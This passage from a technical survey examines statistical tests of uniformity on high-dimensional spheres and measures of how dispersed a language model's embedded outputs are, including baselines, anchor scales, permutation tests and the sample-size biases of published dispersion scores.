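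Reverbel found a related problem in low dimensions. If an axial pattern weakens at a suitable rate as the sample grows, Jupp's procedure keeps choosing K = 1, which gives a test that can't detect the pattern. Reverbel therefore requires K to be at least 2. In simulations on the ordinary sphere with 200 to 1,500 points, the modified test detected such patterns and the original did not, but the modified test had somewhat less power against a single preferred direction.

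In 768 dimensions that loss would be much larger. For ten uniform samples, the degree-1 part of the sum has a standard deviation of about 37 and the degree-2 part about 730, so the sum is practically the Bingham statistic. For anyone who wants both tests at this size, it would be better to standardise the two parts before combining them.

### Projections onto a line

Another approach reduces the problem to one dimension. It draws a random direction, takes each sample's cosine with it, and compares these n numbers with the known distribution of a single cosine under uniformity. Jiang and Pham describe a version that Cuesta-Albertos and colleagues published in 2009, which makes the comparison using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest gap between the observed and expected cumulative shares. The test repeats this for many directions and rejects uniformity if the smallest p-value is unusually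 small. A p-value is the probability, under uniformity, of a result at least as extreme as the observed one. Later tests average over all directions instead.

Projecting ten high-dimensional samples onto a single random direction reveals little about them. If each pair of samples has a cosine of c, their projections have a correlation of c, so a cosine of 0.02 produces a correlation of only 0.02 among ten numbers. The test can recover such a pattern only by combining many directions. Jiang and Pham know of no theory for the power of these tests in high dimensions.

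Searching for the direction in which the samples look least uniform doesn't solve the problem. Ten uniform samples are almost at right angles to each other, so each has a cosine of about 1/√10 = 0.32 with the direction of their average, almost nine standard deviations above zero. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance in that direction is therefore almost 1, its maximum, even though the null hypothesis is true. More generally, Jiang and Pham give the error of the largest distance over all directions as order √(p/n), which is no help when the dimension p is much larger than the number of samples n.

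Borodavka and Ebner (2023), in *A general maximal projection approach to uniformity testing on the hypersphere*, also search over directions. They average a power of the projections and look for the direction where this average departs most from its expected value under uniformity. The first power gives the Rayleigh test again. The second gives a test related to the Bingham test that uses only the most extreme eigenvalue, which suits departures along a single axis. The third and fourth powers correspond to skewness and kurtosis and require a numerical search. These higher powers are of little use for ten nearly perpendicular points, because the best direction points at one of the samples. That sample's projection is 1 and the others are near 0, so the average is about 0.1 however the ten are arranged.

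### The whole distribution of cosines

Jiang and Pham's own test compares the distribution of all the observed pairwise cosines with the one expected under uniformity. For each t between −1 and 1, it takes the share of pairs whose cosine is at most t and subtracts the share expected under uniformity. The statistic T is the largest absolute difference.

The test is justified by a theorem that a distribution on the sphere must be uniform if the cosine between two independent draws from it has exactly the null distribution. With enough samples in a fixed dimension, the test will therefore detect any departure from uniformity.

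Under uniformity, T multiplied by the square root of the number of pairs approaches the limit of the classical Kolmogorov–Smirnov test when n and p both grow, with no condition on their relative speed. The 5% critical value is therefore

1.36 · √(2/(n(n − 1))),

which is about 0.20 for ten samples. This is simpler than in low dimensions, where the dependence between cosines remains and the limit has no usable formula.

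The test can also reject because the cosines are too regular. With the earlier model of 100 fixed answers, every cosine is exactly zero whenever a set of ten contains no repeats. The Rayleigh statistic is then 0, the Bingham statistic is −4.5 and the largest cosine is as small as it can be, so none of those three tests rejects. But the share of cosines at or below a given value jumps from 0 to 1 at zero, where the expected share for uniform points is 0.5. T is therefore 0.5, far above 0.20.

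Jiang and Pham prove a similar result for p + 1 small patches centred on the corners of a regular simplex, provided that p is much larger than n². Their new test succeeds in this case, while the other three fail. They also consider vectors whose coordinates have very heavy tails before the vectors are scaled to length one. Most pairs of such vectors are nearly perpendicular, but a few are unusually close or nearly opposite. The packing test and the new test detect this pattern reliably, but the Rayleigh and Bingham tests do not.

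This breadth comes with some loss of power. In Jiang and Pham's simulations, the test was slightly weaker than the Rayleigh test against one preferred direction, and slightly weaker than the Bingham test against points confined to a subspace. Of the four tests, only this one had good power against both of these patterns and against concentration along an axis. The simulations used 80 samples for the first two patterns and 400 for the axis, so the comparison doesn't directly apply to ten samples.

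With ten samples, the test is insensitive to isolated events such as one near-duplicate pair, which changes the observed share by only 1/45, or about 0.02. Reaching the threshold gap of 0.20 takes about nine of the 45 cosines on the wrong side of some value. The lean of 0.02 moves the expected share by at most about 0.22, just above the threshold.

### How strong a pattern must be

Theory also gives the strength below which no test can reliably find a pattern. The usual model for a single preferred direction is the *von Mises–Fisher distribution*, whose density is proportional to exp(κt), where t is now the cosine of the angle between a point and the preferred direction. The concentration parameter κ is 0 for the uniform distribution, and the points cluster more tightly around the preferred direction as κ increases.

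*Testing uniformity on high-dimensional spheres against monotone rotationally symmetric alternatives* (Cutting, Paindaveine and Verdebout, 2015) shows that, among tests unaffected by rotating the data, the Rayleigh test is the most powerful against weak patterns of this kind. The detection limit is at κ of order p^(3/4)/√n. When κ is well below that, no test can be reliable, even with large samples.

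When κ is much smaller than p, the average vector has a length of about κ/p, so the true mean pairwise cosine is about κ²/p². At the detection limit this equals 1/(n√p), which is the standard deviation of the measured mean cosine up to a constant factor. The true mean cosine must therefore be at least comparable to the noise in its measurement to be detected.

If the direction is known in advance, as when a monitor checks for drift towards the average embedding of last week's outputs, the limit falls to √(p/n). The best test averages the samples' cosines with that direction, multiplies by √(np) and rejects uniformity if the result is above 1.645. For ten samples, an average cosine of 0.019 is enough. The lean that shifted the mean pairwise cosine by 3.7 standard deviations shifts this test's statistic by about 12. The Rayleigh test cannot use the known direction because it checks every direction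 at once.

For an axis, Jiang and Pham prove that when p is much larger than n, the limit is at κ equal to p/2 minus a term of order √(pn). Earlier work by Cutting and colleagues put the limit at κ of order p^(3/2)/√n, but only when n is much larger than p. At n = 10 and p = 768, that formula gives about 6,700, which is too high because the points start to form two obvious clusters at the ends of the axis once κ passes p/2 = 384.

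For κ below p/2, the variance of the points along the axis is about 1/(p − 2κ), compared with 1/p in the uniform case. At the limit, this variance is about 1 + √(p/n) times its uniform value, or nearly ten times for ten samples, but it is still only 1.3% of the total. Jiang and Pham show that their test reaches this limit, but the proof requires n^(1/4) to be large compared with log p. For ten samples, n^(1/4) is 1.8 and log p is 6.6, so the result is a better guide to the limit than to the test's performance at this size.

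The last pattern is a uniform distribution on a subspace of k dimensions. When p is much larger than n, detection is possible once the share of missing dimensions, 1 − k/p, is of order 1/n. Jiang and Pham's test and the Bingham test can both detect the pattern at this share, while the packing test needs a larger one, of order 1/log n. The Rayleigh test rejects at most half the time, because the mean cosine becomes more variable but stays centred on zero. A version that also rejects for very negative values works if k is a vanishing fraction of p.

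| Pattern | Detection limit | At n = 10, p = 768 |
|---|---|---|
| One direction, unknown | κ of order p^(3/4)/√n | κ ≈ 46, mean cosine ≈ 0.004 |
| One direction, known | κ of order √(p/n) | κ ≈ 9, mean cosine ≈ 0.0001 |
| An axis, p much larger than n | κ = p/2 minus order √(pn) | κ ≈ 345 |
| A subspace of k dimensions | k = p(1 − order 1/n) | k ≈ 690 |

The last column sets the unknown constants to 1, so it gives only a rough scale, and reliable detection requires a larger departure from uniformity. With ten samples, the Rayleigh test rejects 80% of the time when the mean cosine is about 0.014, or κ is near 90. The Bingham test rejects at least that often when the points lie in about 460 or fewer of the 768 dimensions. If the points vary evenly in only 50 dimensions, the Bingham test almost always rejects, while the Rayleigh test rejects about a third of the time.

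### Critical values for five to twenty samples

All the limits for growing p also assume that n grows, and five to twenty is not large. Fortunately, nobody needs a limit theorem here. The null hypothesis has no unknown parameters, so a computer can produce as many uniform sets as necessary:

1. Draw n vectors of p independent standard normal numbers and divide each by its length. The normal distribution looks the same in every direction, so these are uniform points on the sphere.
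2. Compute all n(n − 1)/2 cosines and, from them, the test statistic.
3. Repeat this 100,000 times with the same n and p.
4. Take the value that 5% of the simulated statistics exceed. This is the critical value.
5. Compute the same statistic for the real outputs and reject uniformity if it is larger. The p-value is the number of simulated statistics at least as large as the real one, plus one, divided by 100,001.

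With 100,000 repetitions, the actual rejection rate under uniformity is within about 0.15 percentage points of 5%. The simulation only has to run once for each combination of n and p. *A unified approach to goodness-of-fit testing for spherical and hyperspherical data* (Ebner, Henze and Meintanis, 2023) extends the use of artificial samples to other distributions on the sphere. The method requires only that the user can sample from the distribution being tested. If that distribution has unknown parameters, the user must estimate them first, which isn't necessary when testing uniformity.

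Running several tests on the same outputs raises the chance of wrongly rejecting uniformity. Four tests at the 5% level can together reject up to 20% of uniform sets. To correct for this, someone running four tests should compute all four p-values for every simulated set, keep the smallest from each, and compare the smallest p-value from the real outputs with these simulated minimums.

The next table gives approximate critical values at p = 768. They are calculated by treating the cosines as independent normal variables, with a small correction for skewness in the Rayleigh test. A simulation should produce very similar values.

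| The test rejects uniformity at the 5% level if | n = 5 | n = 10 | n = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rayleigh: the mean cosine exceeds | 0.019 | 0.009 | 0.0044 |
| Bingham: the root-mean-square cosine exceeds | 0.049 | 0.042 | 0.039 |
| Packing: the largest cosine, ignoring sign, exceeds | 0.101 | 0.117 | 0.131 |
| Jiang and Pham: the largest gap exceeds | 0.41 | 0.20 | 0.098 |

The first row follows from the standard deviation of the mean cosine, which is 0.0114 for five samples, 0.0054 for ten and 0.0026 for twenty. The packing threshold rises with n because, with more pairs, at least one is more likely to be close by chance. For five samples, Jiang and Pham's formula gives 0.43 instead of 0.41, so it is slightly too strict.

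For ten outputs with a mean pairwise cosine of 0.5, a little below the value for the model split between surgery and waiting, the standardised Rayleigh statistic is 9 × 0.5 × √384, or about 88. The critical value is near 1.6, so the test rejects uniformity. The statistic is 39 with five samples and 186 with twenty, while the critical value hardly changes. The test would probably reject uniformity for any set of real outputs, because text encoders place even quite different answers at cosines far above 0.009.

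## What should a set of answers be compared with?

Real outputs fail a uniformity test because answers to one prompt share a topic and because most text encoders give even unrelated texts a positive average cosine similarity. Neither has much to do with how much a model varies, so a fair comparison has to allow for both.

### The baseline cosine of an encoder

A natural baseline is the expected cosine between two texts drawn independently from a large, varied corpus. It equals the squared length of μ, the average embedding of the corpus, because the expected dot product of two independent vectors is the dot product of their averages. If an encoder spread texts evenly over the sphere, μ would be zero. Ren, Sun and Liang (2025), in *Correcting Mean Bias in Text Embeddings*, estimated μ for 38 encoders from 100,000 Wikipedia sentences and found lengths from 0.19 to 0.86, which give baselines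 from 0.04 to 0.74. They favored encoders with a long μ when they extended their panel, so a typical encoder may have a lower baseline.

Researchers call this uneven use of directions *anisotropy*. In 2019 Kawin Ethayarajh found that the vectors inside BERT and GPT-2, two early language models, lie in a narrow cone. In *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, Parupudi (2026) measured an average cosine of 0.996 between random pairs of sentences embedded with GPT-2's own vectors. Encoders trained to compare sentences are less extreme, but they still vary widely. The table includes Jina AI's measurement of its own encoder, from *On the size bias of text embeddings and its impact in search*.

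| Encoder | Texts | Typical cosine of unrelated pairs | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| all-MiniLM-L6 | sentences from seven datasets | 0.02 | Parupudi |
| BGE-base | sentences from seven datasets | 0.32 | Parupudi |
| E5-large | sentences from seven datasets | 0.70 | Parupudi |
| multilingual-e5-large-instruct | Wikipedia sentences | 0.72 | Ren and colleagues |
| jina-embeddings-v3 | documents of about 120 words | 0.34 | Jina AI |
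| text-embedding-3-small | model answers to different prompts | 0.11 | Schaeffer and colleagues |

These recent measurements cover encoders from 2024 or earlier, so anyone using a newer one should measure its baseline first. Even a version update can change the baseline. The data from Ren and colleagues imply a baseline of 0.67 for bge-base-en and 0.35 for version 1.5. Some encoders also accept an instruction before the text, which can change the baseline too. For multilingual-e5-large-instruct, an instruction to classify the text raises it from 0.72 to 0.86.

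The baseline also depends on the kind of text. *Where A Small Language Model Helps in Invoice Categorisation* (2026) reports average cosines of 0.3 to 0.5 between invoice texts under SBERT, a sentence encoder. Encoders in the SBERT family have baselines near zero on varied sentences, but invoices resemble each other, so their baseline is higher.

An encoder with a high baseline can still rank sentence pairs well, but cosine values cannot be compared across encoders. In *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?*, Tacheny (2026) compared six encoders with human ratings of sentence pairs. The encoder e5-base gave 83% of the pairs a cosine of at least 0.8, yet it ranked the pairs slightly better than the other five did. Pairs with a cosine near 0.8 had an average human rating of 0.76 (on a scale from 0 to 1) under one encoder and 0.19 under another.

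The cosine between unrelated texts depends on the encoder, which affects any score that treats uniformity as its maximum. The semantic isotropy score of Bhardwaj and colleagues is the von Neumann entropy of the cosine matrix (the entropy of its eigenvalues, scaled to sum to one) divided by log n, so its maximum is 1. Ten unrelated texts would score almost exactly 1 if every pair had a cosine of 0.04, but 0.49 if every pair had a cosine of 0.72. Bhardwaj and colleagues compare topics under one encoder at a time, so this doesn't undermine their results, but readers need to know the encoder to interpret a score of 0.49.

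### What a shared prompt adds

Sharing a prompt raises the cosines much further. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended prompts, and embedded them with text-embedding-3-small. In 79% of cases the mean pairwise cosine of the 50 answers was above 0.8, while randomly paired answers from the whole collection had cosines between 0.1 and 0.2. Two randomly paired answers nearly always belong to different prompts, so they would have a low cosine even if no model ever repeated an idea. The gap is therefore not strong evidence that models repeat themselves.

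Schaeffer and colleagues looked instead at pairs of answers that respond to the same prompt with different ideas. They identified these pairs on up to 50 of the original prompts, both by clustering the embeddings and by having a language model label the ideas. The median cosine similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of the pairs were above 0.8. On this encoder, then, the shared prompt and the way models write account for much of the gap between 0.11 and 0.8, even when the answers' ideas differ.

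There is still some evidence of repetition, because same-prompt pairs in the original data exceed a similarity of 0.8 two to three times as often as the pairs with different ideas. Neither team collected human answers to the same prompts, so we don't know how much of this repetition is specific to models. Jiang and colleagues now describe their random pairs as a reference for the scale of similarity, not as a matched baseline.

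### A scale with two anchors

Anyone who runs a monitor can make the same kind of comparison with *reference sets*, collections of outputs of known character embedded with the same encoder. Two of them are enough for a scale. The lower anchor shows what low dispersion looks like: take one answer, reword it several times without changing its claims, and compute the mean pairwise cosine. The upper anchor does the same for answers that really differ. If a is the mean cosine for the paraphrases, b the mean cosine for the differing answers and c the mean cosine for the prompt of interest, then

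position = (a − c) / (a − b).

The position is 0 if the outputs are as similar as paraphrases and 1 if they are as different as the upper anchor. It can also fall outside this range. If a model repeats itself nearly word for word, the position is below 0 because the outputs are more similar than paraphrases.

*Is This Your Final Answer?* (2026) uses a paraphrase anchor to filter out redundant text. For each of its original premises, it generated 50 paraphrases, embedded them with all-mpnet-base-v2 and computed the cosine similarity of all 1,225 pairs. This gave a threshold of 0.8124, and the paper concludes that at most 5% of the texts accepted below it are redundant. That conclusion doesn't follow if the threshold is the value that 5% of paraphrase pairs fall below, because the redundant share of accepted texts also depends on how many candidates are paraphrases. If 900 of 1,000 candidates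 are paraphrases, 45 of them and at most 100 new texts get through, so at least 31% of the accepted texts are redundant.

The upper anchor is harder to build. Answers to unrelated prompts are easy to collect, but they differ in topic as well as in content. Answers to an open prompt share the right topic, but Jiang and colleagues found that a model may give much the same answer every time. Whoever builds the set therefore has to check that the answers differ, or make them differ by asking for a different specific idea each time.

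Both anchors should be about as long as the real outputs. Jina AI found an average cosine similarity of 0.25 between single sentences, 0.34 between whole documents and 0.66 between texts made by joining ten documents. The company attributes this to longer texts covering more subjects and so overlapping more. If the paraphrases were one sentence long and the answers 500 words, the answers' position between the anchors would partly depend on length.

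As an illustration with made-up numbers, suppose a model writes ten answers of about 100 words on the career of an obscure chemist, and their mean pairwise cosine similarity is 0.72. Ten rewordings of one answer have a mean of 0.90. For the upper anchor, the model invents ten deliberately different careers for the same chemist, which have a mean of 0.60. The position of the answers is (0.90 − 0.72) / (0.90 − 0.60) = 0.6, more than halfway from rewordings to different careers. If the upper anchor were answers to unrelated prompts, with a mean of 0.15, the position would be only 0.24. The invented careers are the better anchor because even a model that made up everything would write about a chemist.

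Tacheny's alternative needs no anchors for each prompt. For each encoder, he fits an increasing function that converts a cosine into the human rating it usually corresponds to. This reduced the average gap between two encoders' scores for the same pair from 0.18 to about 0.075. The function is curved, so the cosines in a dispersion score should be converted before they are averaged. The converted values also depend on the raters' instructions, and they no longer matched human ratings on two datasets with different instructions.

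### Testing a claim of spread

A position of 0.6 is estimated from ten outputs, so it could be partly luck. A uniformity test doesn't show whether the outputs are tightly clustered or spread out. Under nearly every encoder in the table, the Rayleigh test would usually reject uniformity even for ten texts on unrelated subjects, so a rejection doesn't establish that outputs are clustered. The model with 100 fixed answers usually passes the test, so passing doesn't establish that outputs are spread out.

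A hypothesis test is less likely to reject its null hypothesis when the data are weak. Someone who wants to show that outputs are spread out should therefore start from the null hypothesis that they are close together, with a true mean pairwise cosine of at least some threshold d, and try to reject it. Having too few samples will then tend to leave the question open rather than support the claim of spread. Drug regulators reverse the usual null hypothesis in the same way when they require a maker of generic drugs to reject the hypothesis that its product differs from the original by more than a set margin.

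The 45 cosines from ten outputs are not independent, since each output is used in nine of them. Pairing the first output with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on gives five independent cosines. If at least half of all possible pairs had a cosine of d or more, the probability that all five fall below d would be at most 1/32, or about 3%. So if all five are below d, we can reject that hypothesis at the 5% level, whatever the distribution of the cosines.

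Strictly, this is a claim about the median cosine. To test the mean, we can apply a t-test to the same five values if we assume they are roughly normally distributed. Suppose the five cosines in the chemist example are 0.66, 0.71, 0.74, 0.69 and 0.73, and d is 0.75. All five are below d, so the first test rejects. Their mean is 0.706 with a standard error of 0.014, which puts it 3.1 standard errors below d. The t-test requires 2.13, so it also rejects. If one of the five had been 0.78, the first test would not have rejected.

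This method uses only five of the 45 cosines, so it is not the most powerful possible, but it shows how little five outputs can establish. They form only two separate pairs, and the probability that both fall below d can be as high as 1/4. Twenty outputs form ten separate pairs, and at least nine must fall below d.

Researchers should choose d before looking at the outputs, and the choice depends on the claim. The example uses 0.75, the midpoint between its anchors. If the claim is only that the answers differ by more than rewording, d can be just below the paraphrase anchor, such as 0.85. If the claim is that they are nearly as varied as ten invented careers, d would have to be about 0.65, and a mean cosine of 0.72 across ten answers doesn't support that claim.

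Reference prompts can also supply the cutoff directly. *LLMs Uncertainty Quantification via Adaptive Conformal Semantic Entropy* sets its cutoff for answering or abstaining from held-out prompts, for example 1,000 of them, whose answers carry labels for correctness. The same idea works for tightness:

1. Collect 99 prompts to which the model is known to give one answer in different words.
2. Draw ten outputs for each and compute the mean pairwise cosine.
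3. Take the fifth-lowest of the 99 values as the cutoff.

If a new prompt is of the same kind, its value is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 5% probability of falling below the cutoff. Sampling noise needs no separate correction, because every value in the ranking comes from ten outputs. The guarantee depends on *exchangeability*, meaning that the new prompt could just as well have been one of the 99, so the 5% probability isn't guaranteed if a cutoff from trivia questions is applied to medical advice.

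### Centring and whitening

Another way to deal with the baseline is to remove it from the embeddings. *Centring* subtracts μ from every embedding and rescales the result to length one. If the rest of each embedding is nearly perpendicular to μ, as Ren and colleagues assume, a cosine of c becomes

(c − m) / (1 − m),

where m is the baseline, the squared length of μ. With a baseline of 0.72, a cosine of 0.90 becomes 0.64 and one of 0.80 becomes 0.29. With a baseline of 0.04, they hardly change.

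The formula is linear, so centring doesn't change which of two sets is more dispersed under the same encoder. It makes the numbers easier to read by moving the baseline for unrelated texts to zero, but it removes little of the similarity that comes from answering the same prompt. With text-embedding-3-small, whose baseline is about 0.11, two answers with different ideas would still typically have a cosine of about 0.67 after centring.

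Ren and colleagues also tried removing the whole component of each embedding along μ. They show that this method is less sensitive to errors in the estimated length of μ, and it did better than subtraction on search tasks for 35 of the 38 encoders.

*Whitening* also rescales the principal directions so that they all have the same variance, which would make the embeddings look much more like uniform points. In tests by Ren and colleagues, it made all five encoders worse, by 0.6 to 5.2 percentage points on a large benchmark. When Parupudi removed the ten strongest directions, the rank correlation between cosines and the reference labels rose from 0.32 to 0.42 on nine encoders whose variance was concentrated in a few directions, but fell slightly on the other ten encoders. Directions with high variance often carry meaning, and whitening shrinks them while magnifying directions that hold mostly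 noise.

Errors in the estimated variances probably don't explain the damage. If every true variance is 1, the estimates from N independent texts in p dimensions lie roughly between (1 − √(p/N))² and (1 + √(p/N))². With 100,000 texts and p = 768, they lie between 0.83 and 1.18. With only twice as many texts as dimensions, they would lie between 0.09 and 2.9, so whitening needs far more texts than dimensions.

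Ten outputs are too few to estimate these numbers. At p = 768, the covariance matrix has 295,296 distinct entries. Ten points vary along at most nine directions, so at least 759 of the estimated variances are zero, and whitening would divide by zero. Entropy formulas have the same problem. Nguyen and colleagues give the entropy of a normal distribution as half the sum of the logarithms of the variances, plus a constant, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity.

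The mean μ and the variances must come from a separate corpus. If the ten outputs are whitened using only the nine directions they span, they always form a regular simplex in which every cosine is −1/9, whether they were near-copies or ten different stories. Centring the outputs on their own average loses almost as much information, because their mean cosine then ends up near −1/9 in every case.

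### Permutation tests

If the reference set consists of outputs to the same prompt, we can compare the two sets without any assumption about the encoder. Suppose there are five outputs from last week and five from today, and the question is whether today's are more dispersed. A *permutation test* works as follows:

1. Compute the mean pairwise cosine of each set, and subtract today's from last week's.
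2. Pool the ten outputs and list every way of labelling five of them "today". There are 252.
3. Compute the same difference for each labelling.
4. The p-value is the share of the 252 differences that are at least as large as the real one.

If nothing has changed, the real labelling is no more likely than any other to produce the largest difference. The real labelling is one of the 252, so the p-value can't be smaller than 1/252, or about 0.004. Parupudi's paper reached this kind of limit when a paired test on nine encoders gave p = 0.002, the smallest value possible with nine, because all nine had moved in the same direction.

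The smallest possible p-value depends on the statistic as well as the number of outputs. We could use the average cosine between the two sets to detect any change in the outputs, not only more dispersion. Swapping the two labels leaves this average unchanged, so every value occurs at least twice and the smallest possible p-value is 2/252. Identical outputs also raise this minimum. If all ten outputs are the same, every labelling gives the same difference and the p-value is 1.

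Comparing five new outputs with five old ones can't give a p-value below about 0.004, which is low enough for one prompt but not for many. Someone who checks 1,000 prompts and wants at most a 5% chance of any false alarm could require a p-value below 0.00005 for each. A larger reference set makes this possible. With five new outputs and sixteen old ones, there are 20,349 ways to assign the "new" and "old" labels, so the smallest possible p-value is about 0.000049. The old outputs only have to be collected once.

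The test fails if the reference answers respond to a different prompt. Suppose five new answers have a cosine of 0.7 with each other, twenty reference answers have 0.9, and the cosine between the two topics is 0.2. The new answers are more dispersed than the reference answers. But any labelling that puts two, three or four of them in a group of five with reference answers mixes the two topics, which makes that group look even more dispersed. About a quarter of the labellings do this, so the p-value is 0.25. When the prompts differ, it is better to rank the new prompt's mean cosine among those of many reference prompts, as with the 99 above. The smallest possible p-value is then one divided by the number of prompts in the ranking, so matching the 1/252 of the five-against-five test requires 251 reference prompts.

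## Which dispersion scores change with the number of samples?

The permutation test can compare five new outputs with sixteen old ones because every labelling has the same two group sizes, but people often just compare two scores. When the sets differ in size, many published scores would differ between two prompts even if the model's answers to both were equally dispersed. Set sizes can also differ by accident, for instance when a call fails. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark of methods for detecting fabrication, computes one of its scores from however many outputs are available, up to a fixed maximum, and rejects a set only if it has fewer than two.

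### Pairing an output with itself

The resultant length R is the simplest example. The sum of n unit vectors has a squared length of n²R². Multiplying it out gives n² cosines, one for each ordered pair of outputs. Of these, n compare an output with itself and equal 1. The other n(n − 1) have an average of c, the mean pairwise cosine. So n²R² = n + n(n − 1)c, and dividing by n² gives

R² = 1/n + (1 − 1/n)c.

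This is the earlier formula, rearranged to show where the sample size comes in.

Let ρ be the length of the average embedding over all the outputs the model could give to the prompt. Two independent outputs have an expected cosine of ρ², so the mean pairwise cosine is an unbiased estimate of ρ², even though the pairs overlap. R² is too high by (1 − ρ²)/n on average. If ρ² is 0.5, R² averages 0.60 with five samples, 0.55 with ten and 0.525 with twenty. R is also biased upward, because the average length of several vectors is never less than the length of their average.

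Solving the formula for c removes the bias:

c = (nR² − 1) / (n − 1).

For example, if a paper reports R = 0.9, the mean pairwise cosine is 0.76 with five samples and 0.79 with ten. The corrected value can be negative, and replacing negative values with zero would bring back an upward bias.

Neuroscientists use the same correction, under the name *pairwise phase consistency*, to measure how reliably a neuron fires at the same point in a brain rhythm. They treat each firing time as a direction on a circle. Some neurons fire far more often than others during a recording, so without the correction, those that fire less often would look more consistent than they are.

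### A concentration of 270 from uniform points

The concentration parameter κ of the von Mises–Fisher distribution inherits the bias of R. The usual fitting method, maximum likelihood, picks the κ for which the distribution's average vector is as long as the observed one. Jabbar, Jiang and Popov (2026), in *Unbiased estimation of squared concentration in the Fisher-von Mises-Langevin distribution*, list a common approximation:

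κ ≈ R(p − R²) / (1 − R²).

Ten uniform points at p = 768 have an R of about 0.316, so the formula estimates κ as 0.316 × 767.9 / 0.9, or about 270, although the true value is 0. The estimate is about 430 with five points and about 180 with twenty. A true κ of 270 would mean strong concentration, with an expected pairwise cosine of 0.1, more than ten times the critical value of the Rayleigh test.

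The relative error is smaller for realistic outputs. If the expected cosine is 0.7, the true κ is about 2,140, and the fitted value is typically 30% too high with five samples, 13% with ten and 6% with twenty. Chattopadhyay and colleagues' score, Directional Concentration Uncertainty, uses this kind of fit. They drew ten samples for every prompt, so the inflation hardly affects comparisons within their experiments, but their values would not be comparable with values from sets of five.

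Replacing R with √c, and setting negative values of c to 0, greatly reduces the error. The fitted κ for ten uniform points then averages about 23. Some error remains because the square root turns small positive fluctuations in c into fairly large values of κ, and there are no negative values to balance them.

Jabbar and colleagues prove that κ has no unbiased estimator, whatever the number of samples or dimensions. The distribution depends on κ and the preferred direction only through a single vector, which points in that direction and has length κ. The expected value of any estimator changes smoothly as this vector changes. But if we move the vector along a straight line through the origin, its length falls to zero and then rises again, so the graph of κ has a corner at zero. A smooth curve can't match that corner, so no estimator's expected value can equal κ everywhere. This argument doesn't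 apply to κ², because its graph along the same line is a smooth parabola.

They therefore estimate κ² with a series whose first term is p²c. Each additional term requires two more samples, so ten samples allow five terms. The estimator is unbiased for the shortened series but only approximately unbiased for κ². In a simulation on the circle with 20 samples and a true κ of 1, the squared maximum-likelihood estimate was 40% too high on average, while the five-term series estimate was within 1%. In 100 dimensions with the same κ, none of the estimators did well, even with 100 samples.

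Five terms are also too few when the outputs are tightly clustered. In high dimensions the series is close to p²(ρ² + 2ρ⁴ + 3ρ⁶ + …). With an expected cosine of 0.7, the first five terms add up to only about 58% of κ². A monitor could more simply report c, which is already unbiased and doesn't assume that the outputs have a bell-shaped distribution.

### Distances from the average output

Most other scores are computed without fitting a distribution. To compare them, suppose that every pair of outputs has a cosine similarity of 0.8, however many outputs there are. Real sets come close to this if all the outputs share one component and the rest of each output varies independently in many directions. A score that measures the model's dispersion should not change with the number of outputs here.

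The *covariance trace* is the average squared distance between the outputs and their own average. For unit vectors it equals 1 − R², as Nguyen and colleagues show, and substituting the formula for R² gives

1 − R² = (1 − 1/n)(1 − c).

In the example, the trace is 0.16 with five samples, 0.18 with ten and 0.19 with twenty. It is too low because the outputs are closer to their own average than to the model's true average, which is also why the ordinary sample variance divides by n − 1 instead of n. Multiplying the trace by n/(n − 1) corrects this and gives 1 − c.

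Nguyen and colleagues propose a different score, the *Radial Dispersion Score*. It sums the absolute differences between each output and the average over all p coordinates, then sums these distances over the n outputs, so it grows with every additional output. At p = 768, it is about 44, 94 and 193 for five, ten and twenty samples with cosines of 0.8, if the differences are spread evenly over the coordinates. Dividing by n removes most of the growth and leaves a factor of √(1 − 1/n), which rises from 0.89 to 0.97 between five and twenty samples. Their second version weights each output by its probability. The weights add up to one, so this version is already an average, but it needs the model's token probabilities.

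The paper's argument for the Radial Dispersion Score concerns answers that fall into opposing groups. If the answers' vectors sum to zero, the covariance trace is at its maximum of 1, while the Radial Dispersion Score is provably at least √n. The mean pairwise cosine is then −1/(n − 1), which the paper calls a "geometric signature of semantic disagreement".

That negative value, −1/(n − 1), reflects the size of the set more than any disagreement, and it approaches zero as n grows. Independent outputs have an expected cosine of ρ², which can't be negative, so a negative mean cosine in a sample is due to chance. Exact cancellation is also rare. A model that picks one of two opposite answers at random splits ten samples evenly in only 25% of sets, and it can never split five evenly. Ten embeddings that vary in hundreds of directions practically never cancel.

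When the vectors cancel, the score is no more informative than the trace. Every output is then at a straight-line distance of 1 from the average, so the bound of √n exceeds 1 only because one score adds distances and the other averages them. The coordinate differences can still vary, but only with the orientation of the axes. For example, five points at (0, 1) and five at (0, −1) have a Radial Dispersion Score of 10. Rotating all ten points by 45° raises the score to 14.1 without changing any cosine between outputs.

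### Determinants and volumes

The cosines between n outputs form an n × n matrix with ones on the diagonal, so its eigenvalues add up to n. If all the outputs are identical, one eigenvalue is n and the rest are 0, and if they are all at right angles to each other, every eigenvalue is 1. The determinant is the product of the eigenvalues, and its square root is the volume of the slanted box that the outputs span.

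Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Volume*, use the logarithm of the determinant as a dispersion score. If every cosine is 0.8, one eigenvalue is 0.2 + 0.8n and the other n − 1 are 0.2, so the score is

log(0.2 + 0.8n) + (n − 1) log 0.2.

If every pair of outputs has a cosine similarity of 0.8, the log-determinant of the similarity matrix is −5.0 for five outputs, −12.4 for ten and −27.8 for twenty. Each new output adds roughly log 0.2, or −1.6, so a larger set looks much less dispersed. A cutoff therefore works for only one sample size. A cutoff of −27.8 corresponds to a cosine of 0.8 at n = 20 but about 0.965 at n = 10, where it would flag only answers that are almost identical.

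An exact repeat makes one eigenvalue zero, so the score would be minus infinity. Li and colleagues avoid this by adding 10⁻¹⁰ to every eigenvalue. The logarithm is most sensitive to the smallest eigenvalues, so this addition can strongly affect the score, although they argue that it doesn't because 10⁻¹⁰ is negligible next to the largest eigenvalue. If ten outputs are all at right angles except for two identical ones, the zero eigenvalue contributes log 10⁻¹⁰, or −23, and the score is −22.3. Ten outputs with cosines of 0.8 score −12.4, so nine different answers and one repeat score as much less spread out than ten similar answers. Repeats also become more likely as n grows, especially if the answers are short.

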